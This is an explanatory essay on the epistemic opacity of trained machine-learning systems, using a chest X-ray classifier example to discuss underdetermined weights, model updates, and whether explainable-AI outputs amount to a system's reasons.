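# Epistemic opacity of trained machine-learning systems and the use of their outputs as evidence

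## What makes a trained system opaque?

A trained system is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that an automatic procedure has fitted to data. No person writes the rules it uses to turn an input into a result. Such systems read medical scans, predict the shapes of proteins and produce text, often with high accuracy. Their makers can describe the fitting procedure and print out every weight, yet they usually cannot say what in a given input led to a given result, or why it should lead to that result. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and justified belief). It raises the question of how far a person may rely on a result that nobody can explain.

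Suppose a doctor runs a patient's chest X-ray through such a system, and it returns "pneumonia, 0.9". An output is whatever a system returns for a single input. Here it is a label with a score, but in other cases it is a protein structure or a paragraph. The doctor herself has found a fever, crackles over the right lung, and a faint shadow on the X-ray.

The shadow on the film is first-order evidence. It bears directly on whether the patient has pneumonia, because inflamed lung tissue fills with fluid and blocks more of the X-rays. If the system's output supports pneumonia, it does so indirectly, much as a colleague's verdict would, by indicating that the film contains evidence of pneumonia. Evidence about the existence, merits or significance of other evidence is called higher-order evidence.

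Philosophers also distinguish two senses of "reason". A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of a belief or an action. The shadow is a normative reason to believe that the patient has pneumonia, even if the doctor overlooks it. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone actually based a belief or an action. If a doctor diagnoses pneumonia only because her last three patients had it, her motivating reason is those earlier cases rather than the shadow, and it is a poor reason.

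The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If 80 in 100 patients with pneumonia show such a shadow, and 10 in 100 patients without pneumonia do, the ratio is 8. A doctor who put the odds of pneumonia at one to four before looking at the film would multiply by 8 and get two to one, a probability of about 0.67. The 0.9 in the output is not a likelihood ratio. To find the output's ratio, she would need to know how often the system returns a score like that for patients with the disease and how often for patients without it. A list of past cases could supply both frequencies, even if nobody knew what in the films the system responds to. But the frequencies may differ at another hospital, and a person who does not know what the system responds to has little warning of this.

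### What opacity is

The usual definition comes from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a given time if X does not then know some "epistemically relevant" element of it. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time. The X-ray system may be less opaque to an engineer who knows which hospitals supplied the films than to the doctor who uses it, and it may become less opaque to both if somebody later finds out what it responds to. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, because no human can examine and justify every step of the computation.

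His explanation is that the computations are too fast and too complex for people to follow. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed doesn't matter. A modern computer does even the simplest sum too fast for anyone to watch, but a programmer can still understand it afterwards from the code and logs. Size is a more serious obstacle, since reading a very long run line by line could take more than a lifetime.

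Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that the definition leaves open which elements are relevant. If they are large, such as one complete solution of the equations, they clearly matter, but there are few enough that a scientist can know their results, so the process is not opaque. If they are small, such as single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each of them matters. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the extent that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, object that the definition also leaves "know" undefined. On their account, an algorithm is opaque to someone who lacks justification for its input, its procedure or its output. The input includes the relation between the user's image and the images used in training, so even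 a doctor who took the X-ray herself may lack justification for it.

When the question is whether to believe an output, it is fairly natural to count an element as relevant if learning about it should change someone's confidence in that output. Learning that the system gives weight to a mark left by the scanner should change that confidence, but learning the result of the four-thousandth multiplication, by itself, should not.

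### From rules to weights

The doctor's tool could be built in two ways. In the first, a programmer consults some physicians and writes a rule that the tool should report pneumonia if the temperature is above 38 °C and the X-ray shows a shadow in the lower lung. The rule may be bad, but anyone can see what it relies on. Whoever chose each condition can also defend it, because fever accompanies infection and fluid in the lung casts a shadow.

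In the second, the designers choose only a general form, a formula with adjustable weights that turns an input into an output. They collect training cases, here films with known diagnoses, set the weights to some starting values, and run the program on the cases. Another formula, the loss, measures how far the outputs are from the known diagnoses, with a larger number for a worse fit. The program then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much. This set of slopes is called the gradient. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the cycle many times. This procedure is called gradient descent, and when it stops, the weights stay fixed. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes the aim as automating the search for a function that approximates the unknown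 one behind the observed data.

The designers supply the form, the cases and the measure of error, but no one states at any point in this procedure that a shadow indicates pneumonia.

### A shadow and a scanner mark

A very small example is enough to show what can go wrong. Let a film have two features, each either present (1) or absent (0): a shadow on the lung, and a mark that one of the hospital's scanners leaves in the corner of the film. The system computes

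score = w_s · shadow + w_m · mark + b

and converts the score into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The weights w_s and w_m and the constant b are the numbers that training has to find. For a patient with pneumonia the loss is −log p, and for a patient without it −log(1 − p), averaged over all the training cases.

Now suppose the hospital happened to use the marking scanner for exactly those patients who had a shadow. Of the 200 training films, 100 have both shadow and mark, and 90 of these came from patients with pneumonia. The other 100 have neither, and 10 of these came from patients with pneumonia. Since shadow and mark have the same value in every case, the score is always (w_s + w_m) · shadow + b, so the loss depends only on b and the sum of the two weights. The loss is lowest when the outputs match the frequencies, 0.9 and 0.1, which requires b to be about −2.2 and the sum to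 be about 4.4. Every pair of weights with that sum fits equally well.

| w_s and w_m | Shadow and mark | Neither | Shadow, no mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 and 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2.2 and 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 4.4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

These three systems agree on all 200 films, and they would agree on any further films from the same hospital as long as its practices stayed the same. If a patient has a shadow but the film came from a different scanner, the first system outputs 0.9, the second 0.5 and the third 0.1. A doctor who sees 0.9 for a patient with both features cannot tell from the output which system she is using.

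If both weights start at zero, training produces the middle row of the table. The slope of the loss for w_s is the average of (p − y) · shadow, where y is 1 for a patient with pneumonia and 0 for one without. For w_m it is the average of (p − y) · mark. These averages are equal because the two features have the same values, so the weights stay equal throughout training. With a step size of 1, both go to 0.2, then to about 0.35, and eventually to 2.2. Nobody decided that a scanner mark should count exactly as much as a shadow, and nothing in the films favours that division over any other.

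Changing the starting values changes the result. If w_m starts at 1 and w_s at 0, the gap of 1 between them never closes, and the patient with a shadow and no mark gets 0.38. With the starting values swapped, the same patient gets 0.62. Engineers normally start large networks from random numbers, so there is usually some gap. A choice about data entry can also change the result. If both weights start at zero but a programmer records the mark as 10 instead of 1, the slope for w_m is ten times as steep, and each unit of w_m adds ten times as much to the score. The score then depends almost entirely on the mark, and the patient gets 0.10.

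This system is easy to read, since it has only three numbers and anyone who looks at them can see how much the mark counts. The example illustrates only the problem of where the weights come from. When the data don't fully determine the weights, they can reflect accidents of the starting point and the encoding, and a high score on the training cases is not evidence that the data did fully determine them. In a system of realistic size, it is also hard to find out what the weights do together.

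### Kinds of opacity

People who call a system opaque may mean different things. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on how machines "think" distinguishes three kinds of opacity, which Kubyshkina and Petrolo label intentional, illiterate and intrinsic. Opacity is intentional when a company keeps its system secret, and illiterate when a user lacks the training to read code. It is intrinsic when it comes from machine learning itself, through a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a great many dimensions and the way human beings reason. Disclosure and education can address the first two kinds, but they do little about the mismatch, which remains even for a skilled engineer with full access.

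Creel addresses that remaining case by distinguishing three kinds of knowledge the engineer might have. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run, including the actual hardware and data used. A person can have one of these without the others. When cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, an engineer can't discover this from the algorithm or the code. Researchers found integration errors in two standard cosmology software packages only when they implemented the same model in both and compared the results, even though scientists knew what the packages were meant to compute. For the X-ray system, the missing knowledge is mainly functional. The engineer has the code and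 can log the run, but lacks a statement of the rule by which the system turns films into diagnoses.

A machine-learning system involves two algorithms, the training procedure and the trained model it produces. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, stress that the procedure for training a deep neural network (a system that passes its input through many layers of simple units joined by weighted connections) is transparent at both the algorithmic and the structural level. Public repositories hold well-maintained implementations of it, and students in a first course often have to write their own. The trained network, however, is opaque, because in general nobody can say what rules it uses to get from input to output.

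In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its weights. He attributes both kinds of opacity to deep networks. A network can be training-opaque even to someone who knows the rule for updating its weights, because that person usually still cannot tell why particular examples, in a particular order, led to a particular weight's value. The order matters because how much an example changes the weights depends on the network's state when the example arrives, so the same examples affect two copies of a network to different degrees if the copies receive them in different orders.

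Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, draws a similar distinction between how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes in response to data, and what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. Boge holds that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity and that only deep networks have it. Søgaard doubts that it is unique to deep networks, if it is anything like inference-opacity, because researchers commonly find other kinds of learned models just as hard to interpret. The distinction is still useful. In the shadow-and-mark system, one can trace the complete history of the three weights and also read off what they do. Someone given the same weights with no record of their training could still read off what they do, but could not trace their history. With a large network, someone who had the complete training record, including every film and every step, might still be unable to tell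 what the weights do.

### Why access to every weight does not help

Trained systems are opaque partly because of their size. Buijsman and Durán (2024) write in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that a typical machine-learning model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions. Looking at one weight per second without stopping, a person would need about 32 years to view a billion weights and about 32,000 years to view a trillion. Søgaard thinks size alone is enough to produce inference-opacity. To test this, he takes a kind of model that everyone regards as transparent, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then questions), and enlarges it. A person can't follow a tree with millions of nested conditions, even though each condition is clear.

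In the hand-written rule, the symbol "temperature" stands for the patient's temperature wherever it occurs. A network's weights do not stand for things in this way, even for a reader with time to examine them all. Buijsman and Durán note that such models contain no explicit representation of physical quantities, and Duede makes the same point by granting that a network is fully transparent as mathematics. All its weights can be inspected, but they lack an interpretation in terms of lungs, films or whatever else the network is about. Researchers call a representation "sub-symbolic" when its elements have no meaning of their own, and "distributed" when many elements together represent one feature and each element helps represent many features.

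A network with two hidden units (units between the input and the output) is enough to show why weights are hard to interpret. Its inputs are shadow and mark, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. The first unit computes shadow + mark, and the second computes shadow − mark, with any negative result set to zero. The output is the sum of the two units. The mark has a weight of +1 in the first unit and −1 in the second, but its effect on the output depends on the patient. If the patient has a shadow, the output is 2 with or without the mark, because the mark adds 1 to the first unit and subtracts 1 from the second. If the patient has no shadow, the mark raises the output from 0 to 1, because the second unit cannot fall below zero to cancel the increase in the first. No single weight contains this information. A reader can work it out on paper for two units, but in a network with dozens of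 layers and thousands of units per layer, the effect of almost every weight depends on a great many others.

Following a trained network's computation step by step does not explain its output. Creel grants that someone with the weights and the input data could trace how thousands of units respond to a new image and so predict how the network will classify it. That person would still not know why the classification succeeded, how much each unit contributed, or why another network might classify the image differently. Søgaard adds that even telling whether two networks compute the same function can be hard, because their parts can appear in a different order without affecting the result. Ten interchangeable units have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

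Researchers have ways to examine a trained system beyond reading its weights, and some of these methods group units into patterns that people can name. How far to trust these methods is a separate question, but the existence of this field is some evidence that the weights alone are not enough to understand the system.

### Are other programs, and people, any less opaque?

A sceptic may say that this kind of opacity is not unique to trained systems, since nobody can follow everything that happens in a large climate model or a radiologist's brain either.

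The facts behind the complaint are correct. Creel discusses climate models that scientists have assembled over many years from separate models of atmosphere, ocean, ice and vegetation, and held together with "kludges", local fixes that make the whole run but have no basis in theory. Such a program can be functionally opaque even to the people who wrote every line of it. Simulations were the original examples of epistemic opacity. If Søgaard is right that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, a hand-written program the size of a large network would be inference-opaque too. If the complaint is only that nobody can follow the steps, trained systems differ from other large programs in degree.

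The length of a computation is only part of what makes it opaque. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their program checked 1,834 cases and ran for more than a month, and no one can verify its work by hand. Yet, as Duede and Davey observe, Appel and Haken could in principle say at any moment which case the machine was checking and what stage of the check it had reached, "just as we might". The program followed the steps they would have followed themselves, only faster and without tiring. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that was trained on graphs known to be four-colourable and graphs known not to be, and that has never made a mistake. Its computation is also too long to survey. One might know which graph it is processing, but nobody knows what algorithm it uses to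 evaluate the graph.

A simulation is closer to the program than to the network. It starts from equations that somebody thinks describe the world, and on Beisbart's account, the results of a correct run must follow, at least approximately, from those equations and the initial conditions. The equations may be wrong, but people can debate them before the simulation runs. The X-ray system has no such statement of what the computation should do with a film, only examples of films with the right answers. In the shadow-and-mark case, those examples were compatible with three systems that give different answers for the next patient.

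Even a kludge was written by someone who knew which fault it was meant to repair. The program can become opaque when that person retires and the knowledge disappears. In a trained network, nobody ever knew why a given weight has its value, beyond the fact that adjusting it that way lowered the loss. This seems specific to training. The network counts the shadow because doing so reduced the error on the training cases, and it counts the scanner mark for the same reason. In a hand-written rule, the two reasons would differ, and someone would see that the reason for counting the scanner mark was bad and delete the line.

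The comparison with people is harder, because a radiologist also learned from examples and cannot inspect her neurons. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the notion of epistemic opacity to large language models. He writes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind an output in real time, and he doubts that they always could afterwards. In the comments, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran remarked that relying on human experts involves much the same opacity, and Schliesser agreed. Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, objected that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy acted as it did, but cannot do the same with a language model. Schliesser was sympathetic but did not want to rule out that the models' inner steps may become easier to audit.

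How the radiologist learned explains the difference better than human self-knowledge does, because people are often wrong about why they judged as they did. Besides seeing films and verdicts, she was told what a lung is and that the marks in the corner of a film come from the machine. She can therefore disregard the mark even if she has never seen it without the shadow, or the shadow without it. Gradient descent on the 200 films has no access to that information unless somebody builds it into the form of the system or into the data. The contrast is less stark for the many systems that now learn from enormous bodies of text containing such facts, but here too nobody can tell from the weights whether a given fact has had the right influence on a given output.

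### When the system changes

The discussion so far has assumed that the weights stay fixed after training. In practice, developers often retrain a system because the data it receives in use drift away from its training data, for example when a hospital buys new software or the population around it changes. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that retraining creates its own kind of opacity, called update opacity. It occurs when experts who inspect the system cannot, in general, say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Hatherley classes it as a kind of inference-opacity that concerns the relation between two versions rather than the workings of one.

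The small system also illustrates this. Suppose both weights are 2.2, so that a patient with a shadow and no mark gets 0.5. A second hospital then contributes 100 films that show a shadow and no mark, 90 of them from patients with pneumonia. The two features no longer always occur together in the data, and retraining moves w_s to 4.4 and w_m to 0. The patient who got 0.5 now gets 0.9. Patients with both features still get 0.9 and patients with neither still get 0.1, so a check on the original 200 films would find no change.

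That update was an improvement, at least for patients like those at the second hospital. But suppose the new films had come from a clinic for people with old scars on their lungs, where only 10 of the 100 had pneumonia. The same procedure would have lowered the output from 0.5 to 0.1, and the check on the original films would have been just as reassuring. A doctor who sees only that the number has changed cannot tell which kind of update changed it. Hatherley warns that the most recent version is not necessarily more accurate for the case at hand, and cites research in which additional training data reduced a model's overall accuracy.

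Updates can mislead users, who learn by experience when to rely on a system. The doctor may have noticed that scores around 0.5 tend to come with films from the older scanner, and made a habit of using her own judgment in those cases. After the update, her habit is still based on the old version. Hatherley reports a study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted such expectations and the joint performance of people and system dropped sharply, then recovered as the users adjusted. One proposed remedy is to make updates compatible, so that the new version still gets right as many as possible of the cases the old version got right. The choice of cases matters a great deal, because the two retrainings just described would both score perfectly on this measure if the developers computed it on the original films.

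This may be a double standard, since human experts also change their minds and clinical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley concedes that such changes can do harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent, unexplained changes to the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. The reply is that one can ask an expert why she now judges a similar case differently, that small changes in what experts know seldom overturn their judgement across a whole range of cases, and that an expert affects far fewer decisions than a system used at many sites. The first point matters most for belief. It assumes that the expert's answer is some guide to what changed her judgement, which is plausible for a deliberate change of practice but less so for a gradual drift in how she reads medical images.

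Versions can also differ between sites. If two hospitals start with the same product and each retrains it on local patients, a doctor who works at both may enter identical findings on the same day and receive two different diagnoses. The product has the same name at both hospitals, but the track record she remembers may belong to neither version.

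## Can a trained system's inputs be read as its reasons?

When two versions of a system disagree about the same findings, the doctor will want to know why. If two colleagues disagreed, each could give her reasons, such as a shadow in the lower right lung or a high temperature. Explainable AI (XAI) tools produce results that look much like such an answer, typically by listing the parts of an input that mattered most to an output. A doctor who reads "shadow, lower right lung" beside a score of 0.9 may well take the shadow to be the system's reason.

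### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence "the system returned pneumonia because of the shadow" can mean three things. The first is that the shadow caused the output, so the score would have been lower without it. The second is that the shadow is a normative reason to believe the patient has pneumonia. The third is that the system treated the shadow as a reason, taking it to count in favour of pneumonia.

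Any of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the version of the small shadow-and-mark system that gives all its weight to the scanner mark is moved to a hospital that films every patient on the marking scanner. The mark raises every score there, although it is no longer evidence of pneumonia. A shadow on the same film is a normative reason to believe the patient has pneumonia, but its weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the score. Philosophers disagree about whether trained systems ever treat anything as a reason, so a person is a clearer example of the third case. Suppose a doctor believes that pneumonia is more common at full moon, and she counts tonight's full moon towards a diagnosis she had already settled on from the film. She treats the moon as a reason, but it neither produced her diagnosis nor supports it.

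Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, point out that people subject to a system's decisions tend to ask both how an outcome came about and why it is right. A description of how the system works does not directly answer the second question. Kolarova and Schmude add that people will judge a system in normative terms if it appears to act for a reason. People can therefore easily mistake a list of causes for a justification.

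### Explaining machines as we explain people

People usually explain a decision by saying what they believed and wanted, rather than what happened in their brains, and listeners usually accept that. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that explanations of machine outputs can work at the same level. Ideally, an explanation would be complete, faithful to the actual computation, and understandable to the person affected. These aims conflict for deep networks, and explainable AI (XAI) methods often sacrifice completeness, and sometimes faithfulness, to be understandable. Zerilli thinks this is broadly the right approach, though critics see it as a defect of the field. On his view, an explanation is often enough for someone to assess whether an automated decision is justified if it takes the form of a belief-desire explanation, or something close to it, and allows people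 to track how the system behaves.

The philosophical support comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. One can work from its physics, its design, or the assumption that it is a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called the last the intentional stance, and his favourite example was a chess computer. Predicting the computer's next move from its circuits is hopeless in practice, but it is much easier if one treats the machine as an agent that knows the rules and wants to win. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can usefully and extensively predict in this way is an intentional system.

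Zerilli asks that predictions made from an explanation be significantly better than chance, and no worse than those people can make from one another's explanations. Whether an explanation meets this standard can depend on the cases used to test it, as the shadow-and-mark system shows. The explanation "the film has a shadow, and the system takes shadows to indicate pneumonia" correctly predicts all 200 training outputs for all three versions of that system. For a new patient whose film has a shadow and no mark, it correctly predicts the output of only one version. Zerilli could reply that such films belong in the test, and they do, but a person who does not know that the mark matters has no particular reason to look for them.

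Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from the widely held view that people are morally responsible for a decision only if they know enough about it. A person who acts on an opaque system's recommendation may not know enough unless the recommendation is explained to her. Baum and colleagues argue that explanations by reasons are especially suitable here, and they base the argument on cases in which the person and the system disagree, chiefly a hiring decision.

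They also mention a case in which a system recommends the best decision given its information, but the user knows something else that, combined with that information, shows the decision to be terrible. She cannot combine the two if she cannot see what the system relied on. In the hospital, this could happen with a version of the X-ray system that also uses the patient's temperature as an input. The system gives a low score, mainly because the temperature is normal. The doctor knows that the patient took paracetamol, which brings down a fever, an hour before the nurse measured the temperature. If she learns that the normal temperature lowered the score, she can see that the score is probably too low.

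An explanation by reasons would present the normal temperature as the system's motivating reason, and the doctor would then ask whether it is a good normative reason to doubt pneumonia in this patient. It isn't, because of the paracetamol. But all she needed to know about the system was that the normal temperature lowered the score. That is a causal claim, so a correct causal explanation would have helped her just as much.

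In *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, Logins (2025) suggested that XAI methods could improve by moving from causal explanation to explanation by reasons. The paracetamol case does not show what this would add. An explanation by reasons would have to give the doctor information that the cause alone does not, for example that the system would also disregard the temperature if someone added the paracetamol to its inputs.

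### Whether people know their own reasons

One argument for treating machine explanations like human ones is that human explanations are not very good either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and three colleagues review evidence that much human decision-making is far from transparent, and warn against holding machines to an unrealistically high standard. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has made a similar argument using experiments on "choice blindness" by Petter Johansson and colleagues. In one, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the switch, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

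Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts these findings but denies that they make people and machines equally opaque. The argument draws on philosophical work about "mindshaping", according to which people who say what they believe, or why they did something, are often both describing their state of mind and committing themselves to think and act in ways that fit the description. Suppose a radiologist tells a junior colleague that she diagnosed pneumonia because of a shadow behind the heart. She may be partly wrong about what moved her, but having given this reason, she will tend to look behind the heart on the next film. The explanation makes her more predictable, partly because her colleague can question her if she diagnoses pneumonia on that film without finding a shadow.

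Machine explanations usually don't make a system's later outputs more consistent with the reasons given. Peters's main example is LIME, a method that alters the input in many small ways, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For a system that distinguishes flu from food poisoning, it may produce the line "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". Although this resembles something a doctor would say, a separate program produces it without changing the diagnostic system, whose next output is as likely to depart from the stated pattern as before. How accurately such methods identify what mattered is a separate question. Peters worries that users will nevertheless expect the consistency that they rightly expect from people who give reasons.

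The argument is persuasive when people have known each other for a long time, but weaker for single cases. Regulation affects later decisions, and the participants in the photograph experiment were still wrong about the choice they had just made. A doctor who has to decide about one film this afternoon gains little from her colleague being more consistent next month. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and compares one person with one system, leaving aside combinations of the two. That restriction matters because developers can do some of the regulating from outside. If an explanation shows that a scanner mark raised the score, they can retrain the system on films in which the mark and the shadow occur separately, although a doctor using the finished product usually cannot.

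In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) defends a positive role for XAI against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who denies that XAI can supply public justificatory reasons for the outputs of opaque systems. Peters argues that it can, and adds that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even in entirely human science, because induction can always go wrong. This is consistent with the earlier paper as long as reasons that publicly justify an output are distinguished from the system's own reasons for producing it. A shadow visible to everyone on the film may publicly justify a diagnosis even if the system never treated it as a reason and will not respond consistently to shadows in future.

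### Can a black box have motivating reasons?

Peters leaves open whether a trained system has any reasons to report. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (Graff 2025) argues that XAI methods do not reveal any reasons. Graff names Zerilli, and Baum and colleagues, as the philosophers who have explicitly defended the opposite view. Graff groups philosophical accounts of motivating-reason explanation into two main families and argues that black-box models fit neither.

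On causal or dispositional accounts, people act for a reason when certain states or dispositions of theirs produce the action in the right way. If a doctor orders an antibiotic because the film shows a shadow, her belief about the shadow helps cause the order. A trained system also has internal states that help cause its outputs, so these accounts look more favourable to it. Graff objects that a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, since the person takes the consideration to count in favour of what she does. It is unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude.

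In the small X-ray system, the weight of 4.4 for a shadow guarantees that a shadow raises the score. A doctor who takes the shadow as evidence of pneumonia has many further dispositions. She will withdraw the diagnosis if someone tells her that the shadow came from a fold in the patient's gown, and she will want another film if the first one is blurred. The weight gives the system no such dispositions. The objection seems less secure against a large model that accepts text as well as images, since that model may lower its estimate when a user tells it about the gown. The more such dispositions a system has, the harder it is to say what is still missing. A defender of the dispositional view could hold that a system with enough of them does take the shadow to count in favour of the diagnosis, and Graff would then have to say what more a normative attitude requires.

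Interpretative accounts instead require an explanation by reasons to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own point of view. If someone explains that a doctor gave antibiotics before the test came back because waiting might have killed the patient, the listener can see what the doctor thought was good about the decision. Graff draws two conditions from this. First, whoever gives the explanation must be able to accurately answer further normative why-questions about the decision-maker, such as why the risk of waiting mattered more to her than the risk of a needless drug. Second, the decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs that others can recognise. Graff argues that neither black-box models nor the XAI methods designed to explain them meet these conditions.

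LIME does not seem able to show why an input counts in favour of a conclusion from the system's point of view. If its list includes a shadow as a feature supporting a diagnosis of pneumonia, we learn only that shadows raise the score. A physician can explain that inflamed tissue fills with fluid, but that is the physician's reason for the diagnosis, not the system's.

Dennett's chess computer is a better candidate for having reasons than an image classifier, because assuming that it wants to win makes sense of a whole series of moves. The classifier gives one output per film, and it is less clear what the doctor should suppose it wants. The disagreement with Zerilli is about whether an attribution of beliefs and desires has to do more than predict. If prediction is enough, a classifier can have reasons whenever such an attribution predicts its outputs well. But good predictions may not be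 enough if the attribution must also accurately answer "why did that matter to it?"

Graff concludes that causal explanations are a better model for what XAI provides, and that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on a system too much. Graff repeats this argument in a 2026 doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, alongside a broader argument that present and foreseeable AI systems do not have moral reasons. They lack them, on this view, because they do not share in the human "form of life", Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared practices in which words and judgements have their meaning. The argument about XAI does not depend on this more controversial premise.

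The thesis also contains a formal model of moral reasoning, in which reasons are the premises of rules that hold by default. Both the premises and the rules have numbers attached, so several reasons can add up. Graff notes that the model resembles neural networks and sketches how gradient descent might find the numbers. So Graff does not object to representing reasons as weights, but a formal resemblance is not enough to show that a given network treats anything as a reason.

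### A vector of reasons for each neuron

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, interpret each neuron (one of the simple units in a network) as a reason that supports some propositions and opposes others, each with a definite strength. The idea comes from a theory of Leitgeb's in which reasons, rather like forces, can push in different directions and have a combined effect equal to their sum.

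The method starts with a set of situations, which Hornischer and Leitgeb call possible worlds. For an image classifier, each world can be an image together with its correct label. The observer feeds every image to the network and records how active a given neuron is each time. The resulting list of activations is the neuron's reasons vector. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, so "this patient has pneumonia" is the set of all images from patients with pneumonia.

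To find out how strongly the neuron supports a proposition A, the observer first assigns a prior probability to each world, usually the same for all of them. She then multiplies each probability by e raised to the neuron's activation in that world, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Worlds in which the neuron is very active gain probability at the expense of the others. The strength is

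strength for A = ½ · log(odds of A after the update / odds of A before it)

A positive number means the neuron supports A, and a negative number means it counts against A. For a group of neurons, the same calculation uses the sum of their vectors.

Suppose there are four films, two from patients with pneumonia and two from healthy people, so the odds of pneumonia start at 1 to 1. A neuron has activations of 2 and 1 on the pneumonia films, and 1 and 0 on the healthy ones. Raising e to each activation gives multipliers of about 7.39 and 2.72 for the pneumonia films, and 2.72 and 1 for the healthy ones. The totals are 10.11 for pneumonia and 3.72 for healthy, so the odds of pneumonia rise to about 2.72 to 1 and its probability to 0.73. The strength of the neuron's support for pneumonia is half the natural logarithm of 2.72, or 0.5. In one of Hornischer and Leitgeb's networks, a neuron supports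 the proposition that an image shows the digit 3 with a strength of 2.36, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 112.

This multiplier resembles a likelihood ratio, but it does not come from frequencies as a likelihood ratio does. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every pneumonia film and 0 on every healthy one would separate the two groups perfectly, yet its strength would again be only 0.5. Doubling its activations would double its strength without making it better at telling patients apart. The theory's axioms leave the overall scale open, and Hornischer and Leitgeb fix it by convention. The strengths are useful for comparing neurons within the method, but a doctor could not multiply her own odds by them.

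#### What the tests found

Hornischer and Leitgeb first applied the method to LeNet, a classic network that recognises handwritten digits, which they trained to more than 99 per cent accuracy. They used 1,024 labelled images as worlds. Neurons' strengths for and against each digit were low in the early layers and higher in later ones. Each output neuron had a high strength for its own digit and high strengths against the others.

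They then tested for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. For each digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it. While the network was processing an image of the digit, they replaced these neurons' activations with values pointing in the opposite direction. For nine of the ten digits, this always made the network choose a different digit. This is a fairly easy test, since any wrong answer counted as a success. They also tried to make the network choose a particular wrong digit by changing the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for that digit. This worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the digits.

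The method also works on language models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model, Hornischer and Leitgeb looked for neurons that counted towards classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Unaltered, the model classified 91.2 per cent of a fresh sample correctly. When they reversed the five neurons that counted most towards "positive" and set the five that counted most against it to their average, 97.9 per cent of the correct "positive" answers became "negative". The corresponding change for "negative" turned 98.6 per cent of the correct "negative" answers into "positive".

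Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained a network to have stronger reasons, by adding a term to the loss that rewards output neurons for strongly supporting the right label. The resulting digit recogniser was about as accurate as an ordinary one and harder to mislead with noise designed for that purpose. Under such noise it classified 78.6 per cent of images correctly, compared with 69.9 per cent for the ordinary network. Under stronger noise, the figures were 44.6 and 27.1 per cent. Training of this kind partly provides the outside regulation that a fixed system lacks. They describe their work as favouring breadth over depth, and plan to test larger models, harder tasks and more kinds of attack.

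#### Whose reasons are they?

The interventions are good evidence that these neurons influence the outputs, and that the method can find neurons that do so in a predictable direction. But the strengths also depend on which worlds, prior and propositions the observer chooses. Hornischer and Leitgeb note that a world could include more information, such as who wrote the digit, or which digit the writer meant.

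These choices affect whether the method can distinguish the shadow from the scanner mark. If an observer draws her worlds from the 200 training films, where the two always occur together, "the film has a shadow" and "the film has a mark" are true in the same worlds and are therefore the same proposition. A neuron that responds only to shadows and a neuron that responds only to marks can then have identical reasons vectors. She could instead draw her worlds from four other films. Two come from patients with pneumonia and show a shadow, two come from healthy people and show none, and one film in each pair has a mark. A neuron with an activation of 1 for a shadow and 0 otherwise still supports pneumonia with strength 0.5, while a neuron that responds to the mark in the same way has a strength of 0. The method can distinguish the two neurons only if the observer thinks to include such films.

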